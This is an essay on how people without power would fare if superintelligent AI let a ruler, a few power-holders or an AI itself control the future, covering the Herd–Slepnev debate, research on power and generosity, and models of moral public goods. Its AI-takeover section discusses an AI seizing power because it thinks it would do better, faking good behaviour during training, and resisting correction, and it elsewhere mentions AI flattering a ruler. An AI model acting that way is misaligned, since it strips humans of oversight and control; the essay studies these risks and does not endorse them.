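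Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for many purposes. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a hospital, because health helps with both. Once everybody is healthy, they may want very different futures. The first might want minds that feel constant bliss and have hardly any desires, while the second might see little value in such minds.

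Two people who both valued pleasure could also disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if these questions have no objective answers, there is little reason to expect two people to answer them the same way. They might also reflect in different ways, for instance if one trusted her intuitions and the other preferred simple theories. Technology could make them differ more, because one might stay human while the other became a digital mind and redesigned himself.

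However, many present disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. If AI could predict the consequences reliably, their dispute might end. AI could also point out mistakes in their reasoning. A power-holder might then discover that many of its opponents already wanted the same things it did. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much disagreement is of this kind, but they doubt that correcting factual errors would bring people to agree about everything that matters.

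Better information could also divide allies. Suppose two people oppose euthanasia, one because she thinks doctors would abuse it and the other because he thinks it is wrong in itself. If AI showed that a simple safeguard would prevent abuse, she might change her mind, but he would not. So settling the facts would probably change who agrees with whom, and a power-holder who chose allies beforehand could choose badly.

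Some agreement also depends on social pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, which suggests people can come to believe what they first accepted under pressure. But a follower with his own galaxy and nothing to fear would feel much less pressure to keep agreeing with the power-holder.

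A power-holder could try to stop recipients from abandoning certain beliefs by giving resources only to people who promised never to question them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some people would want to reflect only within such limits anyway. Such promises would keep the recipients faithful, but they would also preserve any mistakes in the beliefs.

A power-holder that is unsure of its own values, and wants human stewards for that reason, should not choose only people who agree with it. *The value of moral diversity* warns that a dictator surrounded by flatterers might reason poorly, and suggests that having tens or hundreds of power-holders instead of one would provide most of the benefit of arguing with equals. A dictator that wanted to find its own mistakes would therefore do well to give its critics some independent resources.

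Recipients' changes of mind matter less if the resources are meant for their own benefit. For example, a socialist ruler might give an old comrade a house. The comrade might become a liberal after 500 years of reflection and still enjoy the house, although a ruler who had liked him only for his politics might want it back.

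## Whether strangers would get a share

Almost everyone alive would be a stranger to a power-holder, with no affection or shared beliefs connecting them. Strangers might still live well, because keeping them comfortable would take so few of its resources. But a power-holder might provide that comfort without ever considering whether to give them a substantial share of the universe or a say in its future.

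### Comfort and ownership

Suppose a power-holder controls 4 billion galaxies and gets 1 unit of value from each one it uses for its own projects. A single galaxy would easily keep everyone else comfortable. If it had 100 billion stars, there would be about 12 for each of 8 billion people. The power-holder will give up one galaxy if it values everyone else's comfort at more than 1 unit. One unit is a four-billionth of what it would get from using all its galaxies for itself, so very weak concern for strangers would be enough.

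Strangers would not necessarily receive more if the power-holder cared about them more. If the power-holder valued their comfort at a million instead of 2, they would still receive one galaxy, because one is enough to make them comfortable. They would receive hundreds of millions of galaxies only if the power-holder kept wanting more for them once they were comfortable, or thought they had a right to a share.

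Since the power-holder could take the gift back, the recipients could be far richer than anyone today and still depend on its mood.

### A debate about secure power

In 2026 Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, and Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, debated how risky it would be if superintelligent AI obeyed one person or a small group. They exchanged private drafts for about a month and revised them in response to each other's arguments. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI yet, but Herd is much more hopeful than Slepnev about what a person who controlled it would do.

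Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99% if one person gained lasting control, and the chance that the person would be truly horrible at 1% to 10%. By a good outcome he means roughly one that the people living in it would approve of. He also sees a substantial chance, which he doesn't quantify, that the ruler would eventually spend a large part of the resources on what nearly everyone wants, though he expects the ruler to keep plenty for pet projects. So the 90% to 99% is mainly an estimate of whether strangers would live well. Herd says he is very uncertain, and the estimate rests on argument, not data.

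He starts from the belief that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. People usually look after their children and pets, and few give nothing to charity. Slepnev answers that rich countries still have homeless people whom they could easily house, which suggests that human goodness has a fairly low limit. Both could be right, because a taxpayer who won't pay to house a stranger may still have a little goodwill, and making everyone comfortable would require only a little.

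Herd's next premise is that rulers have mostly done harm because they were afraid, ignorant or short of resources. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have ruined the nobles. Many deaths under dictators came from famines that bad information made worse. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, a party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed. Most monarchs also had to fear for themselves and their families if they lost the throne. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, well informed and rich.

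Slepnev thinks cruelty depends mainly on how much more power the ruler has than the victims, and cites King Leopold II, who treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Herd replies that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber. Slepnev points out that the early United States treated Native Americans terribly even though it did not need their labour, and Herd replies that it wanted their land. These cases cannot show which explanation is right, because the victims were weak and also had something their rulers wanted.

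Rulers who hurt people for no material gain are a better test. Nazi Germany murdered millions of Jews while its war economy was desperately short of workers. Niyazov, the ruler of Turkmenistan, had a large income from natural gas, yet he dismissed about 15,000 health workers in 2004. Hatred explains the murders better than greed does, and Niyazov's decision suggests that a ruler can neglect people even when he can easily afford to help them. Herd could answer that neither ruler was secure, since Hitler was fighting a war and Niyazov feared assassination. But no ruler has ever been secure, so history can neither refute Herd's prediction nor give it much support.

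The third premise is that a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing, because it would only have to tell the AI to make everyone rich. Slepnev asks why the ruler would choose existing people when it could create new beings it liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest. Most rulers want other people's love, respect or fear, which gives them a reason to keep people around, but AI companions might be funnier, more attractive and more devoted. Still, a ruler could keep people and have AI companions too, with almost no sacrifice. It would get rid of existing people only if it disliked them, wanted something that their presence spoiled, or did not care about them at all.

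A ruler who wanted to help everyone might also have firm ideas about how people should live. Slepnev imagines one who forces gay people into conversion therapy or tries to mould a new kind of citizen, as the Soviet Union did. Strangers could have every material comfort and still not live well by their own standards.

### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

Herd's most unusual claim is that secure power would make an ordinary ruler a better person. He argues that most people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, and that people grow when they can listen to criticism without feeling threatened. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have centuries to talk with critics and with an honest, extremely capable AI, and Herd doubts that many people could hold a grudge for that long.

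A ruler who is physically safe might still feel insecure. Many people in rich countries have little to fear but worry constantly about what others think of them, and a ruler with the same worry might try to control culture to stay admired. Herd accepts that the ruler would still need admiration, but he thinks the easiest way to win admiration would be to give people what they want. He pictures a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour, which would be a small burden in return for a good life. He concedes that the ruler could instead have the AI engineer everyone's admiration.

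Comfort might make a ruler complacent too. People often examine their lives only after something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment could put off doing so forever. One reader of the debate imagined giving absolute power to a three-year-old who got whatever it asked for and matured only if it asked to. The child would probably not become the best version of itself, and the reader saw no clear reason why an adult would do much better.

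The quality of the AI's advice is another weak point. Slepnev expects rulers to want an AI that agrees with them, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government in any way. Herd answers that a capable AI would flatter its ruler only on request, and that a ruler who had asked for flattery would remember asking. But he grants that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this would lead rulers to ask for flattery.

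Even an honest AI would have to choose which subjects to raise. One AI might keep pointing out contradictions in the ruler's moral views, while another might truthfully tell him that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism or became a Christian. After a century of such conversations, the ruler's values might depend as much on the people who trained the AI as on his own character.

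A ruler's values would also take time to improve. Herd doubts that rulers would bind themselves to their early values, because that would mean giving up freedom. But a vengeful ruler could kill his opponents in his first year, before he had time to become kinder.

### Experiments on power and generosity

Psychologists have tested how power changes people, though only with tiny amounts of it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let participants acting as leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could raise their own pay, but their followers lost 6 units for every 5 the leader gained, so the group's total fell. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders took more for themselves when they had more followers, and also when they had more options. In another with 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first,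 but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose that a leader can take an amount x, and that people consider anything up to n fair. A leader who takes more than n has a utility of

L + lx − θ(x − n)

where L is the leader's starting pay, l is the gain from each unit taken, and θ is the discomfort from each unit beyond the fair amount. If l is 5 and θ is 6, the leader stops at n. If power lowers θ to 4, each further unit is worth taking, so the leader takes as much as possible. A small loss of conscience can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

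The same model gives Herd some support. The leaders in the experiment could always use more money, but a power-holder whose selfish wants were nearly satisfied would have an l close to zero, so even a badly weakened conscience would stop it from taking more. A power-holder who wanted endless shrines would never reach that point.

Power may affect some people more than others. Mead (2018) found that gaining power increased the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism among people with high testosterone. *Out of Control!?* discusses research suggesting that power amplifies people's existing dispositions rather than making everyone more selfish.

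On average, power seems to make little difference to generosity. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found no significant overall effect. But when other people could see what participants did, those with power were more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, they were less helpful by an estimated 0.37 standard deviations, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. These two estimates rest on only 10 and 13 results, respectively.

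Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, showed 140 people either a film chosen to arouse a desire for power or a documentary about China, then asked them to divide money with a girl in need. The film's effect on their giving depended on whether the experimenter was there to record the amount. If powerful people give largely for show, strangers would do best under a ruler who wanted their admiration.

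But some evidence links power to greater generosity. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to sacrifice their own reputation to help others. In another study, of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more money anonymously, while those who felt they had more status gave less. Feeling powerful may not have caused the extra giving, since generous people could feel more powerful. Wealth may also make people a little more generous. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*, reports on an analysis of more than 1,100 results in which people of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative.

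Many of these experiments deserve little weight. In most of the results that Zhu and colleagues combined, participants did something like recalling a time when they had power, rather than getting power over anybody. Independent teams ran 52 replications of social priming, a related method that uses subtle cues to influence behaviour, and none found a significant effect in the original direction. Experiments that give people real power, like those of Bendahan and colleagues, are more convincing, but no laboratory experiment can show what centuries of unchallenged rule would do.

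### The kind of person who wins power

If power mostly amplifies character, who gets it matters a great deal. Herd thinks powerful people are only modestly worse than average, and the evidence from ordinary leadership fits this fairly well. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019) and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders.

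Dictators may be worse than managers. In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros found that experts rated autocrats as less agreeable, more narcissistic and more psychopathic than other political leaders around the world. However, an expert who knows that a leader has jailed his opponents will naturally rate him as disagreeable, so the ratings may partly reflect how autocrats rule rather than their personalities.

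Even a weak link between bad character and success matters when only one person can win. Suppose psychopathic traits and success in gaining power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.1, and the power-holder is a one-in-a-million success. The chance that this person is among the most psychopathic 1% of people would be about 3%, or about 17% if the correlation were 0.3. Nobody knows the correlation for people who seize control of the world, but Herd's estimate of 1% to 10% for a horrible ruler looks reasonable only if the correlation is fairly low. However, many psychopaths are callous without being sadistic, and a callous ruler might still leave strangers alone.

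### Whether rulers would come to want what is good

Herd expects most rulers who reflected for long enough to favour liberty and everyone's welfare, while keeping a good deal for themselves. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the stronger claim that even a dictator would probably work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. A surprising number of their early readers believed this claim.

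The idea requires a dictator who wants to do whatever is best, even if that is something unexpected. Most good motives are not like this. If Alice helps the poor simply because she cares about them, learning that something else would do more good may not change what she does. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that thousands of years of moral reflection would persuade him to spend the money on strangers, but he would probably buy the present anyway. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are wrong.

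Suppose first that moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. A superintelligence might then discover the correct morality and explain it to the ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that this morality would seem very strange to most people, so it could require something very different from what the ruler wanted.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives someone a motive to avoid it. If it does, a selfish ruler has a reason not to learn what is right, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, the ruler could learn what is right and ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more but don't.

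If moral realism is false, there is no correct morality for everyone to discover. On the simplest alternative, subjectivism, an outcome is better from someone's point of view if that person prefers it. People prefer different things, and each cares more about their own starvation than about other people's. A more sophisticated subjectivist might appeal instead to what people would prefer after ideal reflection. But even allies may reflect in different ways, and without an objective standard for reflection, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why everyone should reach the same preferences.

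Many societies have abolished slavery and given women the vote, but such progress may not be repeated for strangers under a power-holder. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the people who suffered from these injustices helped to end them by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do that, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Strangers could still complain, but a strike would achieve nothing if machines did all the work. Digital minds might be even worse off, because their designers could make them enjoy serving and never object.

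The case against convergence weakens strangers' hopes of a large share much more than their hopes of a comfortable life, because people with very different values can agree on providing food and medicine. Even convergence would not guarantee strangers a large share. If the correct moral view were that we should produce as much happiness as possible, a ruler who accepted it might fill the universe with digital minds that needed fewer resources than humans to be happy, leaving very little for existing people.

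### If an AI took power

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AI systems only for behaving well. Developers can also monitor an AI's actions, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than parents can monitor a child's. Davidson found the AI systems of the time kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

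But neither an AI nor a human that seized power would be typical of its kind, so AI systems could have better values than humans on average but worse values among those that seize power. Suppose we could score everyone's values, and humans had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose we also expect AI systems to be better, with an average of 1, but are much less sure about them, so their standard deviation is 3. If only those with scores below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

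Davidson raises this problem but argues that it is less serious than it looks. Whether an AI seizes power probably depends less on how kind its goals are than on whether it respects laws and accepts human correction. An AI that wanted everyone to flourish might still take over because it thought it would do a better job. A takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but it would be only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values.

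Seizing power is stronger evidence about character in a human than in an AI. Davidson suspects that the people most likely to do it are self-obsessed and have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Some would be sadistic or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely for an AI. Like Herd, he notes that such people often behave badly to get ahead, and would have less reason to do so once they had won.

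The comparison depends heavily on how developers train AI. Davidson expects future systems to spend much more of their training on automatically scored tasks, such as software engineering, and much less on learning to be helpful and honest. That might give them drives such as finishing tasks quickly and wasting nothing. An AI with those drives could take over without malice and use most of the universe for things no human would value.

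Critics of the note argued that an AI capable of taking over might behave well during training whatever its goals, because training rewards good behaviour. Its kindness would then be little evidence of how it would treat people it no longer needed. Several critics also argued that almost every human, however unpleasant, wants other humans to exist, while an AI might have no use for company. Strangers who would survive under a vain dictator might therefore not survive under an AI, even if the AI were less cruel.

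### Whether slight concern would be enough

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans at all would destroy them. He argued in *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* that concern for all thinking beings is a human trait that other minds need not share. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, replied that an AI might well care about humans a tiny bit, and that this could be enough to save them.

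Christiano asked what share of its resources an AI would spend on helping weaker beings get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth. He had the impression that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Even a trillionth of the stars in 4 billion galaxies would be about 400 million stars, or one for every 20 people.

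Christiano argues that humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, and that they turned out somewhat kind even though the pressures that shaped them did not especially favour kindness. AI systems learn by imitating humans, and developers reward them for pleasing humans, which seems at least as likely to make them kind. A mind with many different preferences also has many chances to end up with one that favours humans. If that preference is small, acting on it would use almost none of an AI's resources, so training would have little tendency to remove it.

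Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, and that most would not give humans a good future. An AI might grant every wish people made, including foolish ones that destroyed them. Or it might prefer something close to helping humans, such as turning them into different creatures and helping those. Soares thinks humans who met a young alien civilisation would be tempted to teach the aliens about friendship, whether or not the aliens wanted to learn.

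Christiano thought that a being with ordinary kindness would ask the aliens what they wanted, and try something else if they hated the plan. Someone who was afraid of doing harm could also leave them alone. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view during the exchange, giving more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive but change them in ways it preferred. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

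Soares and Yudkowsky later restated their case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI that has all of humanity's values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of those values. The first might give humans a small, pleasant corner of the universe. If the second cared about living things in general, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. If it cared instead about people's present wishes, it might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

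The nematode example shows that concern must have the right object, but not that the right kind of concern is as rare as Soares and Yudkowsky think. AI systems already learn a great deal about what humans mean by a good life, and an AI that wanted to help could ask. It is harder to know whether training would make it want to help. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a 2024 post, described the dispute as unresolved.

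In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. Keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, or fewer than four galaxies out of 4 billion. Storing people as brain emulations might reduce that loss to about a trillionth.

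Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI which took over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. That motive might come from its own preferences or from a deal with others who cared about humans, such as aliens. He gives a small motive about a 20% chance of failing, for instance because the AI was impatient or never got around to acting on it. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that a small motive would exist and stop industrial expansion from killing most people.

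A slight concern for people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, because killing people might make the takeover more likely to succeed. Greenblatt estimates the overall chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

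One reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%, and gave an example of how little such an AI might provide. Suppose it loses 1 unit of value for every human it kills, gains 10 from each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 from each star it uses itself. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars, so it would accept a short delay to avoid killing them. But it would lose 990 units on every star it gave away, so it would give people only what they needed to stay alive.

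## What changes when several actors share power

Under a sole ruler, strangers depend on one person's character. If several actors shared power, one who cared about strangers might be enough. Suppose each power-holder has an 80% chance of caring enough to keep everyone comfortable. There would then be a 20% chance that a sole ruler neglected strangers. With three power-holders whose characters were independent, the chance that none cared enough would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. One who did care could support everyone with a tiny part of a third of the galaxies, and the other two would have little reason to object unless they disliked the strangers.

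Whether anyone would receive much more than a comfortable life depends on what the power-holders could agree on. They might trade with one another or jointly fund something they all value. But each might also wait for the others to fund it, or use threats to get more.

### Trades between power-holders

A power-holder who cared about strangers could help even those living under a power-holder who did not. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a minority who cared about digital minds could bargain with everyone else to treat those minds better, provided that better treatment took few resources. The same kind of bargain could protect human strangers.

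Power-holders would have plenty to trade with one another. Someone who wants to help people alive today needs resources soon and close to Earth, while someone who wants as much worship as possible can wait a million years and may not mind where the worshippers live. The first could give the second many distant stars in exchange for a few nearby ones. They might also differ in their tolerance for risk, and so in how much they value distant galaxies, which aliens may already have settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to find such deals easily and make contracts that nobody could break.

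Trade achieves less when both sides have linear preferences and want the same galaxies for different things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes two people with a galaxy each, one of whom values pleasure and the other freedom. Even if they built a society in both galaxies that gave each of them 99.999% of what they wanted, each would only double the value they started with. A hundred people could gain a hundredfold only if they found a society that was nearly ideal by 100 different standards.

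Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, object that arguments of this kind assume total resources are fixed. One civilisation could specialise in spacecraft engines and another in computers, and trade could let them reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of reach. Trade would make both civilisations richer but would not change what either did with its wealth, so if both wanted copies of themselves, they would fill the extra galaxies with copies.

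### Goods that everyone values a little

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor are more hopeful about moral public goods, which many people want to exist regardless of who pays for them. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem of funding them in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought people might all be willing to contribute if they knew everyone else would. Paul Christiano later coined the term "moral public goods" while arguing against Friedman's son David, who had overlooked the problem.

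Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor show how much could depend on solving it. In their model, people can buy three kinds of goods. Basics are food, shelter and luxuries for oneself. Copies of oneself stand for anything idiosyncratic that a person always wants more of. The third is a consensus good that everyone values slightly, such as new civilisations full of happy people. If someone spends x dollars on basics and y dollars on copies, and everyone together spends g dollars on the consensus good, that person's utility is

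√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g

The value of basics grows with the square root of spending, so each extra dollar spent on them adds less, while the other two terms are linear. Nobody values anyone else's basics or copies. There is $100 trillion to spend in total.

A lone ruler who owns all of it gains 1/(2√x) in utility from one more dollar of basics when he has already spent x dollars on them. A dollar spent on copies always adds 0.025. The two are equal when √x is 20, so he spends $400 on basics and prefers copies after that. A dollar spent on the consensus good would add only 5 × 10^-12, one five-billionth of what a dollar of copies adds, so he spends nothing on it. Copies get everything but the $400.

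If the money were divided equally among 10 billion people, each would have $10,000. Without coordination, each would face the same choice as the ruler and would spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. In total, $4 trillion would go to basics and $96 trillion to copies.

The result changes if all 10 billion people can bind themselves to act together. Whenever one person puts a dollar into the consensus good, everyone else does too, so each dollar a person gives up produces $10 billion of spending on it. That spending is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10^-12 = 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. The value of another dollar of basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05 at x = $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and the remaining $9,900 on the consensus good.

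| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Consensus good | Utility of each decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Everyone in the coordinated group is nearly twice as well off by their own standards as they would be without coordination, even though they have fewer luxuries and no copies. The lone ruler has no reason to give up luxuries or copies.

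The deal works only if more than 5 billion people take part. With N participants, each dollar given up is worth N × 5 × 10^-12, which must exceed 0.025. With 6 billion participants, it would be worth 0.03. Each would spend about $278 on basics, and together they would put about $58 trillion into the consensus good. With 4 billion, it would be worth only 0.02, so they would all rather buy copies.

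The 5 billion figure follows from the authors' assumption that each person values copies 5 billion times as much as the consensus good. They think a ratio of a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio were 3,000, slightly more than 3,000 power-holders would be enough.

Above the threshold, how much people care about the consensus good hardly affects how much they spend on it. If everyone valued it 100 times as much, coordinated spending would rise only from $99 trillion to almost $100 trillion, though spending would fall to zero if everyone valued it a little less than half as much. The authors argue that once enough people share power, what the consensus good is may matter more than how altruistic people are. For example, people might agree to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which the authors think would have no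 value, or to punish wrongdoers far too harshly.

The consensus good might also do little for people alive now. Power-holders could agree to relieve poverty, but that would take a tiny part of their budget. They might spend the rest creating minds that feel nothing but bliss. Existing people without resources would benefit only if the power-holders' shared wishes happened to include helping them.

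### When preferences are not linear

The paper gives two reasons to expect linear preferences to matter most. Very rich people will already have satisfied their other wants, and people with linear preferences may come to own most of the universe because they are more willing to trade a safe share near Earth for a larger, riskier one far away. But the paper treats this conclusion as very uncertain, so it also considers other kinds of preference. In several of these cases, sharing power without coordination makes things worse.

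The actor in the earlier example, with utility ln(x) + kg and k = 0.000001, kept 1 million units of a budget of 10^15 and gave away the rest. If 8 billion people with the same preferences each owned an equal share of that budget, each would have 125,000 units. That is well below the million at which this actor starts to give, so without coordination they would give nothing. One ruler's wants are much easier to satisfy than those of 8 billion people. If the 8 billion acted together, under the formula they would keep only 1 million units in total, which is too little to live on, so the formula cannot be taken literally at that extreme.

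The pattern also appears when concern for the consensus good saturates. Let each person's utility be √x + 0.1√g, where x now covers everything he buys for himself and g is total spending on the consensus good. A lone ruler spends until the last unit of each adds the same utility. This happens when x is 100 times g, so the consensus good gets about 1% of the budget. If 100 people share the budget equally and do not coordinate, each stops giving when his own x is 100 times g. Their combined spending on themselves is 10,000 times g, so the consensus good gets about 0.01%. If they agree to match each other's contributions, each unit a person gives up produces 100 units of the good, and they spend half the budget on it.

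| Number of people | Lone ruler's share for the consensus good | Share if uncoordinated | Share if acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |

A group acting together can give less to the consensus good than a lone ruler would. Suppose each person wants exactly one unit for themselves before anything else, and the group is too small for its members to put the consensus good ahead of that unit. From a budget of 1,000 units, a lone ruler would keep one and give 999, while a group of 500 would keep 500 and give 500. From a budget of 10^15, the difference would be negligible.

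With fixed-share preferences, the number of actors and whether they coordinate don't affect the share of resources that goes to the consensus good. If everyone always spends 10% on it, it gets 10% under a lone ruler, a crowd or a coordinated group. The paper suggests that people today behave much like this, because donors who learn that a charity does far more good than they believed rarely give a much larger share of their income. This is a serious problem for the argument, since it suggests that people would not give a larger share even if coordination made each contribution achieve far more.

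However, fixed shares might change when wealth becomes very large. Forethought notes that they could result from a bargain inside one person's mind, between a selfish part that wants idiosyncratic goods and an altruistic part that wants consensus goods. If both parts have preferences of the same form, the split stays the same at any level of wealth. But if the selfish part's utility is ln(1 + x) and the altruistic part's is g, where x and g are the resources each receives, a standard bargaining rule that maximises the product of the two utilities would give the altruistic part about 90% of a budget of 81,000 units and 97% of a budget of 10^15.

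### Why people might not pay their share

Even people who would all gain from the deal have a reason to stay out of it. In the three-good model, if one person drops out while everyone else pays, she spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, which together are worth 260 to her. She still benefits from the $99 trillion the others spend on the consensus good, which is worth another 495 to her. Her total is 755, compared with 505 if she had paid. Her $9,900 would make no noticeable difference to the consensus good, but if everyone drops out, they each end up with only 260.

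Economists call this free-riding. Owners of some public goods can prevent it by shutting out people who don't pay, as when harbours charged ships a fee that paid for the lighthouse. Nobody can shut people out of a moral public good. Once a threatened species is safe, for example, everyone who wanted it to survive has what they wanted, whether or not they paid.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor at first hoped that people could solve the problem with voluntary contracts, since superintelligent AI would make these easy to write and enforce. An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If it requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires only 90%, each person may hope that enough others will sign without them.

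In one of the authors' examples, 1,000 people each value a dollar of the consensus good at 1% of a dollar of copies. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, and the resulting $900 is worth $9 to everyone. A signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign. In that case the signer gains 9 − 1 = 8. If 900 or more others sign, the signer has wasted a dollar. People are therefore indifferent about signing when

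8 × (chance that exactly 899 others sign) = chance that 900 or more others sign

This holds when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time, even though it offers everyone nine times what they give up.

Larger populations do better if the good is valuable enough. Among 100 million people who value spending on the good 0.1% as much as spending on copies, the same kind of contract would succeed 99% of the time. If they valued it only 0.001% as much, the contract would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would get $900 worth of the good for $1.

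The paper also reviews some cleverer schemes. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a little if the deal fails, but people free-ride because they hope it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding matches private donations, but somebody has to supply the matching money. The paper gives less attention to schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, though these might work better.

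Advanced technology could even create new ways to free-ride. A person who expected to be offered a contract to fund a good could alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about it. The organiser would see that he would never sign and leave him out, and the others would still fund the good he used to want. An organiser could respond by promising in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, and to cancel the deal if any of them refused. But then each side would try to commit first.

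Contracts should be much easier for a few power-holders than for billions of people. Twenty oligarchs could watch one another, and each would know that the deal depended on their own participation. But a group of 20 can fund a consensus good only if its members value it more than a twentieth as much as what they would otherwise buy. In its post on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that this ratio lies between a millionth and 1, with every tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, there is only about a 22% chance that 20 power-holders would be enough and a 50% chance that a thousand would be, while a million would almost certainly be enough.

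### Taxes, and who would collect them

Governments already solve the problem of funding shared goods by making everyone pay. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think taxation is still the best method, so they favour spreading power widely under one government, or a small number of them, that can tax people for the goods they vote for. They oppose a future of millions of independent states with no way to make any of them contribute. Taxation can be unfair to minorities, who may have to pay for things they do not value while their own causes get nothing. Social pressure can also persuade people to contribute, but Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor doubt that it works in communities of more than a few thousand people.

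Goldstein and Salib add that selectorate theory, described earlier, gives democratic leaders a reason to supply public goods. However, the theory covers goods that voters use, like roads and schools. A happy civilisation in a distant galaxy would win a leader votes only if voters cared about it and noticed whether it existed.

Goldstein and Salib are also more hopeful about bargaining. They expect AI to lower the cost of making deals so much that people could negotiate solutions to most problems that markets now handle badly. Lower costs would help two neighbouring civilisations that pollute each other's space, but would help less when a billion people each want the others to pay. In Forethought's example of this, people don't sign the contract even though it costs nothing to write.

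If a few actors held all the power, nobody above them could tax them, so they would have to enforce taxes on one another. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, argue that rich people in effect do this already. When one cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that pursue him, and each keeps paying because he would otherwise be pursued too. Rich countries also support many people whose work the economy barely values, including the old and the disabled, so such an arrangement could survive even if machines did all the work.

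A similar arrangement could support everyone without any government. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which the owners of the robots cooperate only with owners who pay the rest of the population every year. Strangers would then receive an income even if none of the owners cared about them. But the owners could renegotiate at any time, and the people who depended on the payments would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

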